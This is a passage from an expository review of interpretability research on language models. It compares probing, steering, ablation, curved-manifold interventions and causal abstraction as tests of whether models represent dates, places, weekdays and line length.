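The main experiment used Llama-2-7B and 8,000 prompts of the form "… was born in 19", so that the next digit gives the decade. At layer 8, on the last token of the name, the researchers replaced one person's position along a direction $v$ with another's:

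$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v$$

If the model reads birth years from $v$, the swap should move its answer to the second person's decade. The comparison covered an unregularised probe, the ridge probe whose swaps worked best, and a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS adjusts the direction until the swaps have the intended effect on the output, without trying to decode anything.

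| Direction | Decoding error | Error after the swap | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

Both errors are mean squares, the first in standardised years and the second in decades. Swapping along the unregularised probe's direction gave the same error as doing nothing. The ridge probe's decoding error was almost four times as large, but swapping along its direction gave roughly half the error of doing nothing. The ridge and DAS directions are 26.3° apart. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within 3° of a right angle, so these two agree closely, even though the ridge probe was fitted only to decode.

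Components that have no effect individually might still have one in combination, so Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS within the space of the 100 components that the unregularised probe weighted most heavily. They found no direction that changed the answers.

In Llama, testing on held-out people would have exposed the unregularised probe's flaw. Its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on a separate split, while the ridge probe's hardly changed. The same check failed in the second testbed, a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, where the best prediction depends on the probability of each state given the symbols so far. The researchers decoded those probabilities from every sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise could not affect the fit. The unregularised probe decoded them about 40 times more accurately than the best ridge probe, and it also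 decoded better on held-out sequences, but its steering error was about 110 times larger. As with $h_2$ above, its direction carried reliable information that had almost no effect on the output.

The researchers chose the ridge penalty and trained DAS on the same Llama data that they used to score the swaps, so both scores may slightly overstate how well the methods work. People's representations also vary less along the unregularised probe's direction, which made a typical swap there about 13 times smaller than along the ridge direction. The experiment therefore shows that natural variation along that direction doesn't matter, but it doesn't show what a change as large as the ridge swaps would do. Even the DAS direction left a typical error of 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 without any intervention, so no single direction here accounts for most of how the model represents birth years.

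Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions. Gurnee and Tegmark chose theirs by accuracy on held-out names, so the resulting direction may not be the best one for testing whether Llama-2 uses its timeline. An analyst who follows the recommendation should choose the penalty on one set of examples and report the effect on another, because otherwise the result will be biased towards whichever direction happened to work on the first set.

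### Steering dates and quantities

Before that work, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) had shown in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* that birth years can be steered in Llama-2. They used partial least squares, a form of regression that favors directions with high covariance with the target and so tends to avoid irrelevant, low-variance ones. The target was the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct. For each of six properties, including birth year, population, elevation and longitude, they fitted the regression to 1,000 well-known people or places and steered 100 others.

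The unedited 13B model correctly answers that Karl Popper was born in 1902. As the researchers moved the model's activation for Popper along the fifth component they had found, its answers ranged from 1880 to 2012, almost always in the right order. The first component predicted birth years best but steered them less smoothly. At its negative end, the answer jumped to 1619 and then back to 1888.

They scored each property by the rank correlation between the strength of the push and the model's answer. In the 13B model, the average was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Decoding accuracy was evidently a poor guide to how well steering worked. Elevation was by far the hardest of the six properties to decode, with an $R^2$ of 0.43 compared with at least 0.79 for the others, but it was among the easiest to steer. Longitude was easy to decode but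 hard to steer, though the break in its scale at 180° probably lowered its steering score.

A high rank correlation doesn't mean that the answers are plausible. When Heinzerling and Inui steered a model's answer for the population of Zittau, a small town in Germany, the correlation was 0.98, but the answer rose from 12,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth.

The researchers used each property's direction to steer answers about the other properties, measured the rank correlation again, and found large side effects.

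| Model | Effect on the intended property | Effect on other properties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Some of these effects make sense, since someone born later will usually die later. But in the 7B model, a direction affected other properties almost as much as the property it was found for. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model has shared directions for small and large numbers in general, which later layers turn into a year or a height depending on the question. Steering along such a direction would change a birth year even if the model had no timeline. The 13B model seems to also have more specific directions.

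All these prompts required a number as the answer. The paper leaves open whether the birth-year direction also affects which of two people the model identifies as born earlier. Testing this would distinguish a timeline from a general tendency to give larger numbers, because the answer is a name.

### Steering places

The evidence on places is weaker. Chen and colleagues took the activation for a city at layer 12 of GPT-Neo and changed it in 80 small steps, each making a probe's predicted location more or less accurate. They checked which country the model named after "is located in the country of". This is a good question because the answer depends on the city's location but isn't a coordinate.

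Making the location more accurate raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while making it less accurate reduced the model's accuracy to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better locations could not help much.

The two changes also had very different sizes. With a linear probe and squared error, each step towards the true location shrinks the remaining error by some fraction, and each step away increases it by a similar fraction. If that fraction were 10%, 80 steps towards the true location would leave 0.02% of the error, while 80 steps away would multiply it by about 2,000. Such a large push could ruin the model's answers whether or not the model uses locations, and the paper reports no random pushes of the same size for this test.

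In a second experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to read the country from the model's last layer. When they moved Tokyo's activation towards the location of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan and China fell, though not by enough to change the answer. This time they also tested random noise, which had no effect. These results are consistent with the model using a map. But the residual stream carries an edit forward until something cancels it, so the classifier could have picked up the edit directly, even if no layer in between had used it.

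*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, by Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), studied spatial relations described in the prompt, such as "The cup is above the table." Probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified the relation with almost perfect accuracy, which is unsurprising when the prompt states it. The researchers then added a vector for one of six relations at the last token and asked the model where the object was.

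| Relation steered towards | Successes out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| above | 100 |
| below | 100 |
| left | 100 |
| right | 79 |
| in front | 62 |
| behind | 5 |

The overall success rate was 74.3% (446 of 600 cases). Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer towards because it spans several tokens. This doesn't explain the result for "behind", which is one word, or the perfect score for "to the left of", which is four.

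The geometry they measured may explain this better. They built the steering vectors in a three-dimensional summary of the probe directions, where "in front" and "behind" are almost exact opposites. But in the full activations at layer 24, the two lie on axes about 84° apart. The summary may have discarded most of what distinguishes "behind", so that adding the summarised vector had little effect. If so, the model doesn't represent the two relations as opposite ends of one axis.

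Even the perfect scores are hard to interpret. An answer counted as a success if it contained the intended word, and the researchers added the vector just before the model produced its answer. A vector that made the word "above" more likely would have scored 100 without changing any representation of where the cup was. The paper also reports no comparison with random vectors. A better test would steer from "above" to "below" and then ask which object is closer to the floor.

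### How measurement choices create trends

Steering results can also depend on how researchers set up and score the experiment. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined this in 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They steered towards concepts such as Paris and measured how much this raised the probability of related words. With the usual methods, larger models in the Qwen3 family seemed easier to steer.

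The trend depended on three choices:

- The units. The researchers first added each vector at a fixed raw strength. Depending on the model, this amounted to between 12% and 27% of the length of the activation. They replaced it with $h' = h + c\lVert h\rVert\hat d$, where $\hat d$ has length 1, so that the same $c$ always means the same fraction.
- The score. Measuring only the probability of the target word misses whether a push makes many words more likely. The corrected score was $\log p(\text{target}) - \log p(\text{control})$, for example Paris words compared with Tokyo words. To pass, the Paris direction had to raise this score, the Tokyo direction had to lower it, and random directions had to do neither.
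- The layer and strength. A fixed choice can suit one model and not another. The corrected method chose both on some concepts and tested them on the rest.

The last choice had a large effect on the share of concepts that passed:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed layer and strength | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Chosen on other concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

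The second row also covers more concepts, so the rows are not exactly comparable. The fixed setting was two-thirds of the way through the network, but every model did best at about four-fifths. The effect grew as the push got stronger, peaked, and then fell as larger pushes degraded the output, so a study that used a single strength could have measured the effect at any point on this curve.

With all the corrections, steering worked at every model size and showed no significant trend with size. The estimated slope was +0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73, so a moderate increase remains possible. Wu and colleagues say that correcting any one of the three choices (the score, the units, or the layer and strength) removes the apparent trend. Their breakdown supports this only for the score, because it used the corrected score throughout and varied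 only the other two.

In the same study, the researchers decoded a world map from all 17 models, with $R^2$ values between 0.43 and 0.68 on held-out cities. They called this the most consistent of the four parallels with the brain they examined. It was also the only one they tested purely by decoding. The agreement across models is good evidence that such maps can be decoded from most language models, but it is not further evidence that the models use them.

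### Reading a null result

If ablating a direction changes nothing, the model may still use the property. The probe may have found a direction like $h_2$, or the analyst may have edited the wrong layer. Srivastav removed the language direction while Qwen was responding to Chinese prompts. Removing it in the early and middle layers had no effect, and about 89% of the output's characters were still Chinese. Removing it in the final layer reduced that to 17.6%. The prompt was still in Chinese, so later layers could probably recover the language from other tokens after an early ablation.

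When an edit removes information from one component, later components sometimes compensate, which researchers call self-repair. Heinzerling and Inui edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens at once to counteract this. Editing one token in one layer might have shown no effect, even with the same direction.

Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, deals with copies of a property within a single layer. The analyst fits a probe, removes its direction from the activations, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe can decode the property. The analyst checks only then whether the model's behaviour has changed. In the example with two numbers, the first round removes $h_2$ and has no effect on the output. The second removes $h_1$, and the model can no longer use the date.

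Removing many directions is a less specific test than removing one because it also deletes part of anything that correlates with the property. If the property is date, for example, a drop in performance might come from losing genre instead. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage deletion does in general, but doesn't control for correlated properties. The method also leaves copies of the information at other tokens, and later layers can retrieve them through attention.

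### Reading a positive result

Successful steering shows that some later computation responds to the change. It doesn't show that the network makes such changes itself, or that it relies on the direction when nobody intervenes. The interventions involving the "above" vector and the population of 7.5 billion could both have worked even if the network does neither.

Keeping interventions within the natural range helps. Emneby and colleagues copied real people's positions along a direction, partly to avoid activating pathways that the network never normally uses. Ablation also helps because it tests whether the model's normal performance depends on the direction. But ablation and other interventions can give conflicting results, as they did for the depth direction in Sharma and colleagues' bracket models.

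The most convincing positive result would be a set of changes in the model's answers that only a date could explain. Suppose an analyst moves Popper's activation along the birth-year direction to the position of someone born in 1980. The model's answers should then be that he was born around 1980, that he was too young to vote in 1990, and that John Lennon, born in 1940, was older than he was. Its answers should still describe him as a philosopher from Vienna. A general "larger number" direction would probably fail the question about Lennon, and a direction that only promoted the token "1980" would fail the one about voting. None of the studies above ran all of these tests on a date or a place.

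A partial effect may also mean that one straight direction is too simple to describe how the network represents the property. Heinzerling and Inui found that most of the decodable information about each property occupied between two and six dimensions, and they acknowledge that moving activations along only one may give only crude control. If the activations for successive years lie along a curve, moving an activation far in a straight line will take it off the curve, to values that the later layers rarely receive.

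## Intervening on the recovered shape

An intervention can move an activation along the curve on which the activations lie. Unlike moving one activation in a straight line, this can test a claim about structure.

Suppose a model stores the days of the week as seven unrelated vectors, and a later layer matches each vector to its day like a lookup table. Replacing Monday's vector with Thursday's would make the model answer as if the day were Thursday. The same swap would still work if we shuffled the vectors among the days and updated the table to match. It works because the model uses each vector, and the relations between the vectors make no difference.

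A model that uses the shape should behave in more specific ways:

- A point between two items on the shape should give an answer between theirs.
- Equal distances along the shape should produce roughly equal changes in the output.
- An operation in the task should correspond to a movement along the shape. On a circle of days, "two days later" would be a turn by the same angle from any starting day.

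The prediction about operations matters most for structural representation, because Shea and Mallory both require later processing to depend on relations between vehicles.

### Two paths from Monday to Thursday

In this example, the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, with day $k$ at an angle of $2\pi k/7$ and Monday at $k = 0$. Neighbouring days are 51.4° apart, and Thursday is 154.3° from Monday. The shorter arc from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

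The straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the circle. Its midpoint is $\cos(3\pi/7) \approx 0.22$ from the centre and matches no day. The nearest days are Tuesday and Wednesday, both 0.81 away, while Monday and Thursday are 0.97 away.

The table shows what each path predicts for the model's output under three assumptions about how it stores and reads the days.

| Storage and reading | Along a curve through the days in order | Along the straight line |
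| --- | --- | --- |
| A circle, with later layers reading only the angle | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday | the same four days, but Tuesday and Wednesday each take up 14% of the path instead of 33% |
| A circle, with later layers able to handle only points near it | the same four days | something unlike a normal answer in the middle |
| Seven unrelated vectors at right angles | the same four days | a jump from Monday to Thursday |

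The result along the curve is the same in every row because any smooth curve through the seven points in calendar order passes through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way to Thursday, whether or not the days form a circle. A jump along the straight line isn't evidence of a circle either, since unrelated vectors also produce a jump. The informative evidence is what happens at points between the days, and whether the model moves around the circle when it calculates.

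### The first circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles without searching specifically for days. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large set. They then grouped similar directions, and in some of the GPT-2 groups the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. They also found circles of days and months in Mistral 7B.

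They then gave models 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about as many as it would get right by guessing, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

To test whether the two larger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe from the leading five principal components to the point $(\cos 2\pi k/7, \sin 2\pi k/7)$ for day $k$. They then moved the activation to another day's position on this circle and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as swapping the whole activation. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt.

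The plane found by the autoencoder worked nearly as well as the fitted probe. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the day within that plane put the new answer's raw score an average of 2.0 above the old one's, compared with 2.6 for the probe. So the analyst's labels did not create the plane, although they still supplied the target positions within it.

These swaps could also work if the model used a lookup table. Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's activation to each point on a grid, with 100 angles and radii from 0 to twice the circle's, and recorded the model's top answer. The answer depended mainly on the angle. However, a layer that scored each day by its own direction in the plane would also divide the plane into seven sectors. The top answer is always one of seven days, so it can't show whether the output changes gradually or suddenly between days.

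The evidence for a continuous circle came from phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In Mistral's layer 30, the early phrase lay slightly towards Sunday and the late phrase slightly towards Tuesday. The paper plotted these shifts but did not test whether the model used them.

### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight paths directly. They studied Llama 3.1 8B at layer 28 of 32, on the last token of questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

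For each possible answer, they averaged the activations from all the questions that had that answer. They reduced these averages to 64 principal components and drew a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through them. They then drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities, measuring the distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ as

$$d_H(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q \rVert$$

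The output curve for weekdays was also a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours.

Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model from one answer to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, probability moved steadily from each day to the next. Along straight lines, it jumped between days that were not neighbours, and near the midpoint, words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

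The table gives three measurements, each for the curve and then for the straight line. The first is the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The second is how far the outputs deviated from that curve during steering, so lower is better. For the third, the researchers searched for activations that would produce a path of normal outputs, then used $R^2$ to measure how closely these activations followed the activation curve and how closely they followed a straight line.

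| Task | Correlation of distances | Straying from normal outputs | Match to the activation curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. On both curves, the distance between two items is the sum of the steps between them. If the steps are about equal, both distances grow with the number of steps, and their correlation approaches 1 whatever the underlying vectors are. The researchers supplied the order for letters and ages. For days and months, they took it from the angle in the leading two components, so in those tasks the order is a finding about the activations.

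The steering results have a similar problem. The spline passes exactly through every average, so a path along it must include activations that normally produce the answers in between. Steering along the curve also altered only the 64 leading components, while straight steering replaced the whole activation. That difference could account for some of the unnatural outputs.

The search for activations is better evidence because it started from a straight line and was guided only by the outputs, yet the activations it found bent towards the curve. But the path would also bend towards each day as that day became the target if the seven days were represented by unrelated vectors.

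Two further experiments used richer spaces. In one, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words such as "film" and "rain" to a five-by-five grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words across it. Steering along one dimension of a fitted surface moved the predicted position along that dimension of the grid and barely affected the other. The grid existed only in the prompt, so the model could not have learned it from word associations in its training data. In the other experiment, a small network predicted video frames of a car in a valley. Steering in a straight line gave a blurred or ambiguous car at intermediate points, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. A car can be halfway between two positions, but it is less clear what halfway between Monday and Tuesday would mean.

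### Spokes instead of a ring

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, asked whether the space between the days has any meaning in the model. They built the same kind of curve in Llama-3.1-8B but intervened much earlier, at layer 2, on the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They measured the effect at the end of the sentence, in layer 28 and in the output.

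Equal steps around the ring hardly changed the output near each day but changed it sharply between days. To measure this locally, Gupta and colleagues computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how layer 28 changes in response to a tiny change at layer 2. Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive to movement around the ring between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 for Mistral 7B and 1.3 for GPT-2 XL.

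The low-sensitivity regions also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had found that a network often responds little to small changes around the activations it normally produces, so this pattern suggests seven separate states. But the contrast was much weaker for changes in all directions taken together, at 12% in Llama, 30% in Mistral and 1% in GPT-2 XL. The words for days explained part of the pattern in the output, although seven peaks remained after the researchers excluded those words. They acknowledge that nobody fully understands what causes the low-sensitivity regions.

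The experiments on time of day are more convincing. If the ring represented time continuously, the 24 hours of a day should cover about 51°, the angle between neighbouring days, or about 26° either way. In sentences that gave a clock time and a day, the activations moved by at most 6.3°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring.

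Gupta and colleagues then steered prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the hour the model predicted. Moving halfway to the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a separate "late minus early" direction made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, while random pushes barely changed it. The model therefore has a usable representation of time of day that lies off the ring.

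Positions between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. The researchers tested this with sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, activations moved inwards along the spoke of one day instead of around the ring towards the other. When the days were two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. For neighbouring days, the two groups of activations were too close together to separate cleanly.

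Ordinary text did not fill the gaps either. In 32,799 web excerpts, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius. The researchers swapped the other six days into each excerpt and found that the context mostly shifted all seven activations together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven clear clusters.

### Does the weekday evidence conflict?

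The two studies disagree about whether moving around the ring changes the output smoothly, mostly because they intervened in different places. Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. In the same model and on the same prompts, steering the weekday in the question at layer 2 again changed the output in steps, while steering the answer position at layer 28 changed it smoothly.

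A smooth response at layer 28 is weak evidence of a continuous representation, because only a few layers remain before the output. In addition, the activation at layer 2 represents the day in the question, while the one at layer 28 represents the answer.

Steps do not prove that the early activations are discrete, since later layers could round a continuous quantity to the nearest day. However, the time-of-day results make that unlikely, at least if the quantity is time, because a continuous ring should have placed Monday evening between Monday and Tuesday.

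This is a problem for the claim that Llama represents position in the week as a continuous quantity. It doesn't rule out the claim that Llama represents the cyclic order of the seven days, because a mapping can preserve which days are neighbours without representing anything between them. The order in the circles may come from word statistics, and whether the model uses it depends on how it does the arithmetic.

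Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers rather than by moving around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for different concepts, built from features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 units rather than every 12.

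This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues. A model could read "August" from the circle, convert it to 8 and do the addition without the circle. Moving the state to another month's position on the circle would then change the answer to the correct one for that month, even though the addition didn't use the relations between months. The circle would pass the test for use of individual states but fail the prediction about operations.

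### Scoring competing shapes

So far, the analyst has chosen a circle and looked for one. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare it with other shapes. The analyst defines each shape by the distances it predicts. With dates scaled so that 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1, and $\delta$ for the difference between two dates, three of the seven candidates were:

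- a line, with distance $\delta$
- a circle, with distance $2\sin(\pi\min(\delta, 1-\delta))$
- clusters, with distance 0 for equal labels and 1 for any others

A line puts New Year's Eve as far as possible from New Year's Day, while the circle puts them at the same point. For each shape, the method finds a linear map $W$ from activations to three dimensions that reproduces the predicted distances $d_{ij}$ as closely as possible. It scores the map on held-out examples by its stress:

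$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j\rVert - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

A stress of 0 means a perfect fit. The candidate with the lowest stress fits best of those compared, but all of them could be wrong.

Tiblias and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with prompts that gave a time for each of three people, in sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January." Dates generally fitted a circle best. Durations fitted a line on a logarithmic scale, where the step from a day to a week is about as long as the step from a month to several months. The researchers say this result could have come from the prompts, where the durations were spaced logarithmically. For cities, a sphere fitted better than the flat and cylindrical alternatives in all three models.

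Many of the scores were close together, and separating some of the shapes took 500 rounds of resampling. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may hold several geometries at once.

The best shape also depended on the question. Activations at the prompt's last token formed a circle when the prompt asked who took the bus first, but clusters when it asked for the only person born in spring. Tiblias and colleagues take this to mean that the model reshapes its representation to suit the task. But the word "spring" comes just before the last token, so activations could cluster by season simply because the questions contained different season words.

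The circle is also an odd match for the question about who was first. All the dates fall within one calendar year, so answering requires an order that runs from January to December, but a circle has no first point. To answer from the circle, the model would have to treat New Year as the starting point, and the fit doesn't show whether it does.

As a causal test, the researchers added random noise to the activations at the date in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Noise in the subspace they had found lowered accuracy on three tasks, even when that subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces had no detectable effect until those subspaces had about 100 dimensions. If the noise was equally large in both cases, this is good evidence that the model uses information in the subspace they found. The test does not show that the dates are stored as a circle, because noise would also disrupt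 dates stored as a line or as separate clusters.

Models with a better-fitting shape also tended to answer more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.51, but only among the three models that performed above chance.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed account of a network computing with a curve. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text wrapped at a fixed width, as in old emails or printed court rulings. The model receives tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains. It therefore has to compute the current length of the line, compare it with the length of earlier lines, and estimate whether the next word will fit.

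In one example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe could still predict the number of characters so far with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a high score from a linear probe doesn't show that the counts lie on a straight line. Ten learned features each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlapped along the curve. A curve can separate neighbouring counts without making the activations very large, whereas a straight line would have to be extremely long to keep 150 counts distinguishable.

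The model builds the curve from several attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. Each important head in the first layer moves the activation along a nearly straight line, and the sum of these movements is curved. Five of these heads predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reached 0.97.

**The comparison.** Earlier newline tokens carry a second curve, for the width of the line. To compare it with the count, the model uses what the researchers call boundary heads. An attention head scores an earlier token by transforming the current activation with one matrix and the earlier activation with another, then taking their dot product:

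$$\text{score} = (W_Q h_{\text{now}})^\top (W_K h_{\text{newline}})$$

A simplified version with two circles shows why this works. Place count $i$ at angle $\omega i$ and width $w$ at angle $\omega w$. If the head's matrices rotate the counts forward by $\omega\varepsilon$ relative to the widths, the score is

$$\cos\big(\omega(i + \varepsilon - w)\big)$$

The head responds most strongly when $w - i = \varepsilon$, where $w$ is the line width and $i$ is the number of characters so far. A head with $\varepsilon = 8$ would respond equally to 42 characters in a line of 50 and 92 in a line of 100. If the model stored each number along a single direction, the dot product would multiply them, giving 2,100 in the first case and 9,200 in the second.

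Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the model's weights. Before one boundary head's transformation, the directions for counts and widths had a cosine of at most about 0.25, and each count aligned best with the width equal to it. After the transformation, the cosine reached almost 1, and each count aligned with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

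One head isn't enough to determine the distance from the edge, because its output can be similar at different distances. The first boundary head's output, for example, is similar at 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different offsets together produce a curve on which every distance has its own position.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real activations, this boundary predicted when a new line was needed with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing.

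**The interventions.** Deleting the leading dimensions of the count from one early layer greatly worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. In the aluminum example, the researchers also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count $c$:

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They made this change in three early layers on the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to affect whether the model started a new line. Similar experiments on the curve for remaining characters also changed the model's prediction.

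The mechanism also implied a way to make the model fail. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", a marker programmers use to show changes in files. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt, without changing the length of the line, drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs the researchers tried had moderate effects. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

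### Does an operation act on the relation?

The boundary heads come closest to meeting Mallory's demand. Their scores depend on the relation between two activations at different tokens, and the same difference between count and width has a similar effect at many line widths. This is the systematic sensitivity that Shea requires. This sensitivity also helps explain the model's success, because the difference determines whether the next word fits.

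Static word associations cannot explain the count, because the same word can appear anywhere in a line and a fixed vector for it cannot contain its position. The question of whether a structure represents the world or only text also does not arise here, since the length of a line is a fact about the text.

The evidence that the heads compare the two curves comes mainly from their weights. The main interventions changed either the count or the estimate of remaining characters, but not the count and the width together. A direct test of the comparison would add 20 to both. The activations would change substantially, but the model should still start a new line in the same place. Adding 20 to only one should change the model's prediction.

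The study also leaves open how the model determines a single line width when earlier lines differ in length, and how it handles uncertainty in its count. It covers only one model, and its task is unusually convenient because researchers can calculate every relevant quantity exactly. To make a similar case for a timeline, researchers would need to find a component that takes two dates from different tokens and responds to the gap between them, regardless of the specific years.

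## Matching the network to an algorithm

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds months as ordinary numbers. Moving around a circle of months would give the same answers, so correct answers can't show which algorithm a model runs. Causal abstraction is a formal way to test the steps between input and answer.

An algorithm, in this setting, is a set of variables that each depend on earlier ones. It is a causal abstraction of a network if every intervention on one of its variables has a counterpart in the network with the same effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition, in slightly different notation, as

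$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $N_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm $A$, and $\tau$ translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables. Running the altered network and translating the result must give the same values as running the altered algorithm. This is the strictest form of the structural claim, because the mapping has to hold under every intervention as well as in ordinary runs.

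### Swapping an intermediate sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $s = a + b$ and then $s + c$. To test this, the researcher runs the network on one input (the source), records the activation that supposedly holds $s$, and inserts it into a run on another input (the base). This is an interchange intervention, a form of patching for which the hypothesized algorithm predicts the result.

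Take 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 as the base and 6 + 1 + 5 = 12 as the source. In the algorithm, replacing the base's $s = 5$ with the source's $s = 7$ gives 7 + 4 = 11. The network should also output 11, although that is the right answer to neither sum. Other outputs would point to other contents:

| Output after the swap | What the activation seems to hold |
| --- | --- |
| 11 | $a + b$ |
| 8 | $b + c$ |
| 12 | the whole total |
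| 9 | nothing the network uses |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses it to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network. The score needs a baseline, because if $a + b$ is the same in both inputs, a swap that does nothing counts as a success.

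A network can give the right output for every input without matching the algorithm's intermediate steps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that handles all four of its possible inputs correctly. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, and testing each on all 16 ordered pairs of inputs takes 32 swaps. The network fails six of them, so its accuracy on the swaps is 81.25%. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match too.

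For a timeline, the intermediate variable could be the gap between two films' release dates. One question might ask about the gap between films from 1950 and 1960, and another about films from 1990 and 1993. Swapping the gap from the first question into the second should change the second answer from three years to ten.

Even perfect accuracy would not show that the states holding $s$ form a number line, because every swap would also succeed in a network that used a lookup table, as with the days of the week. A test for a number line would need an algorithm that includes an operation on $s$, such as adding one.

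### Learning which subspace to swap

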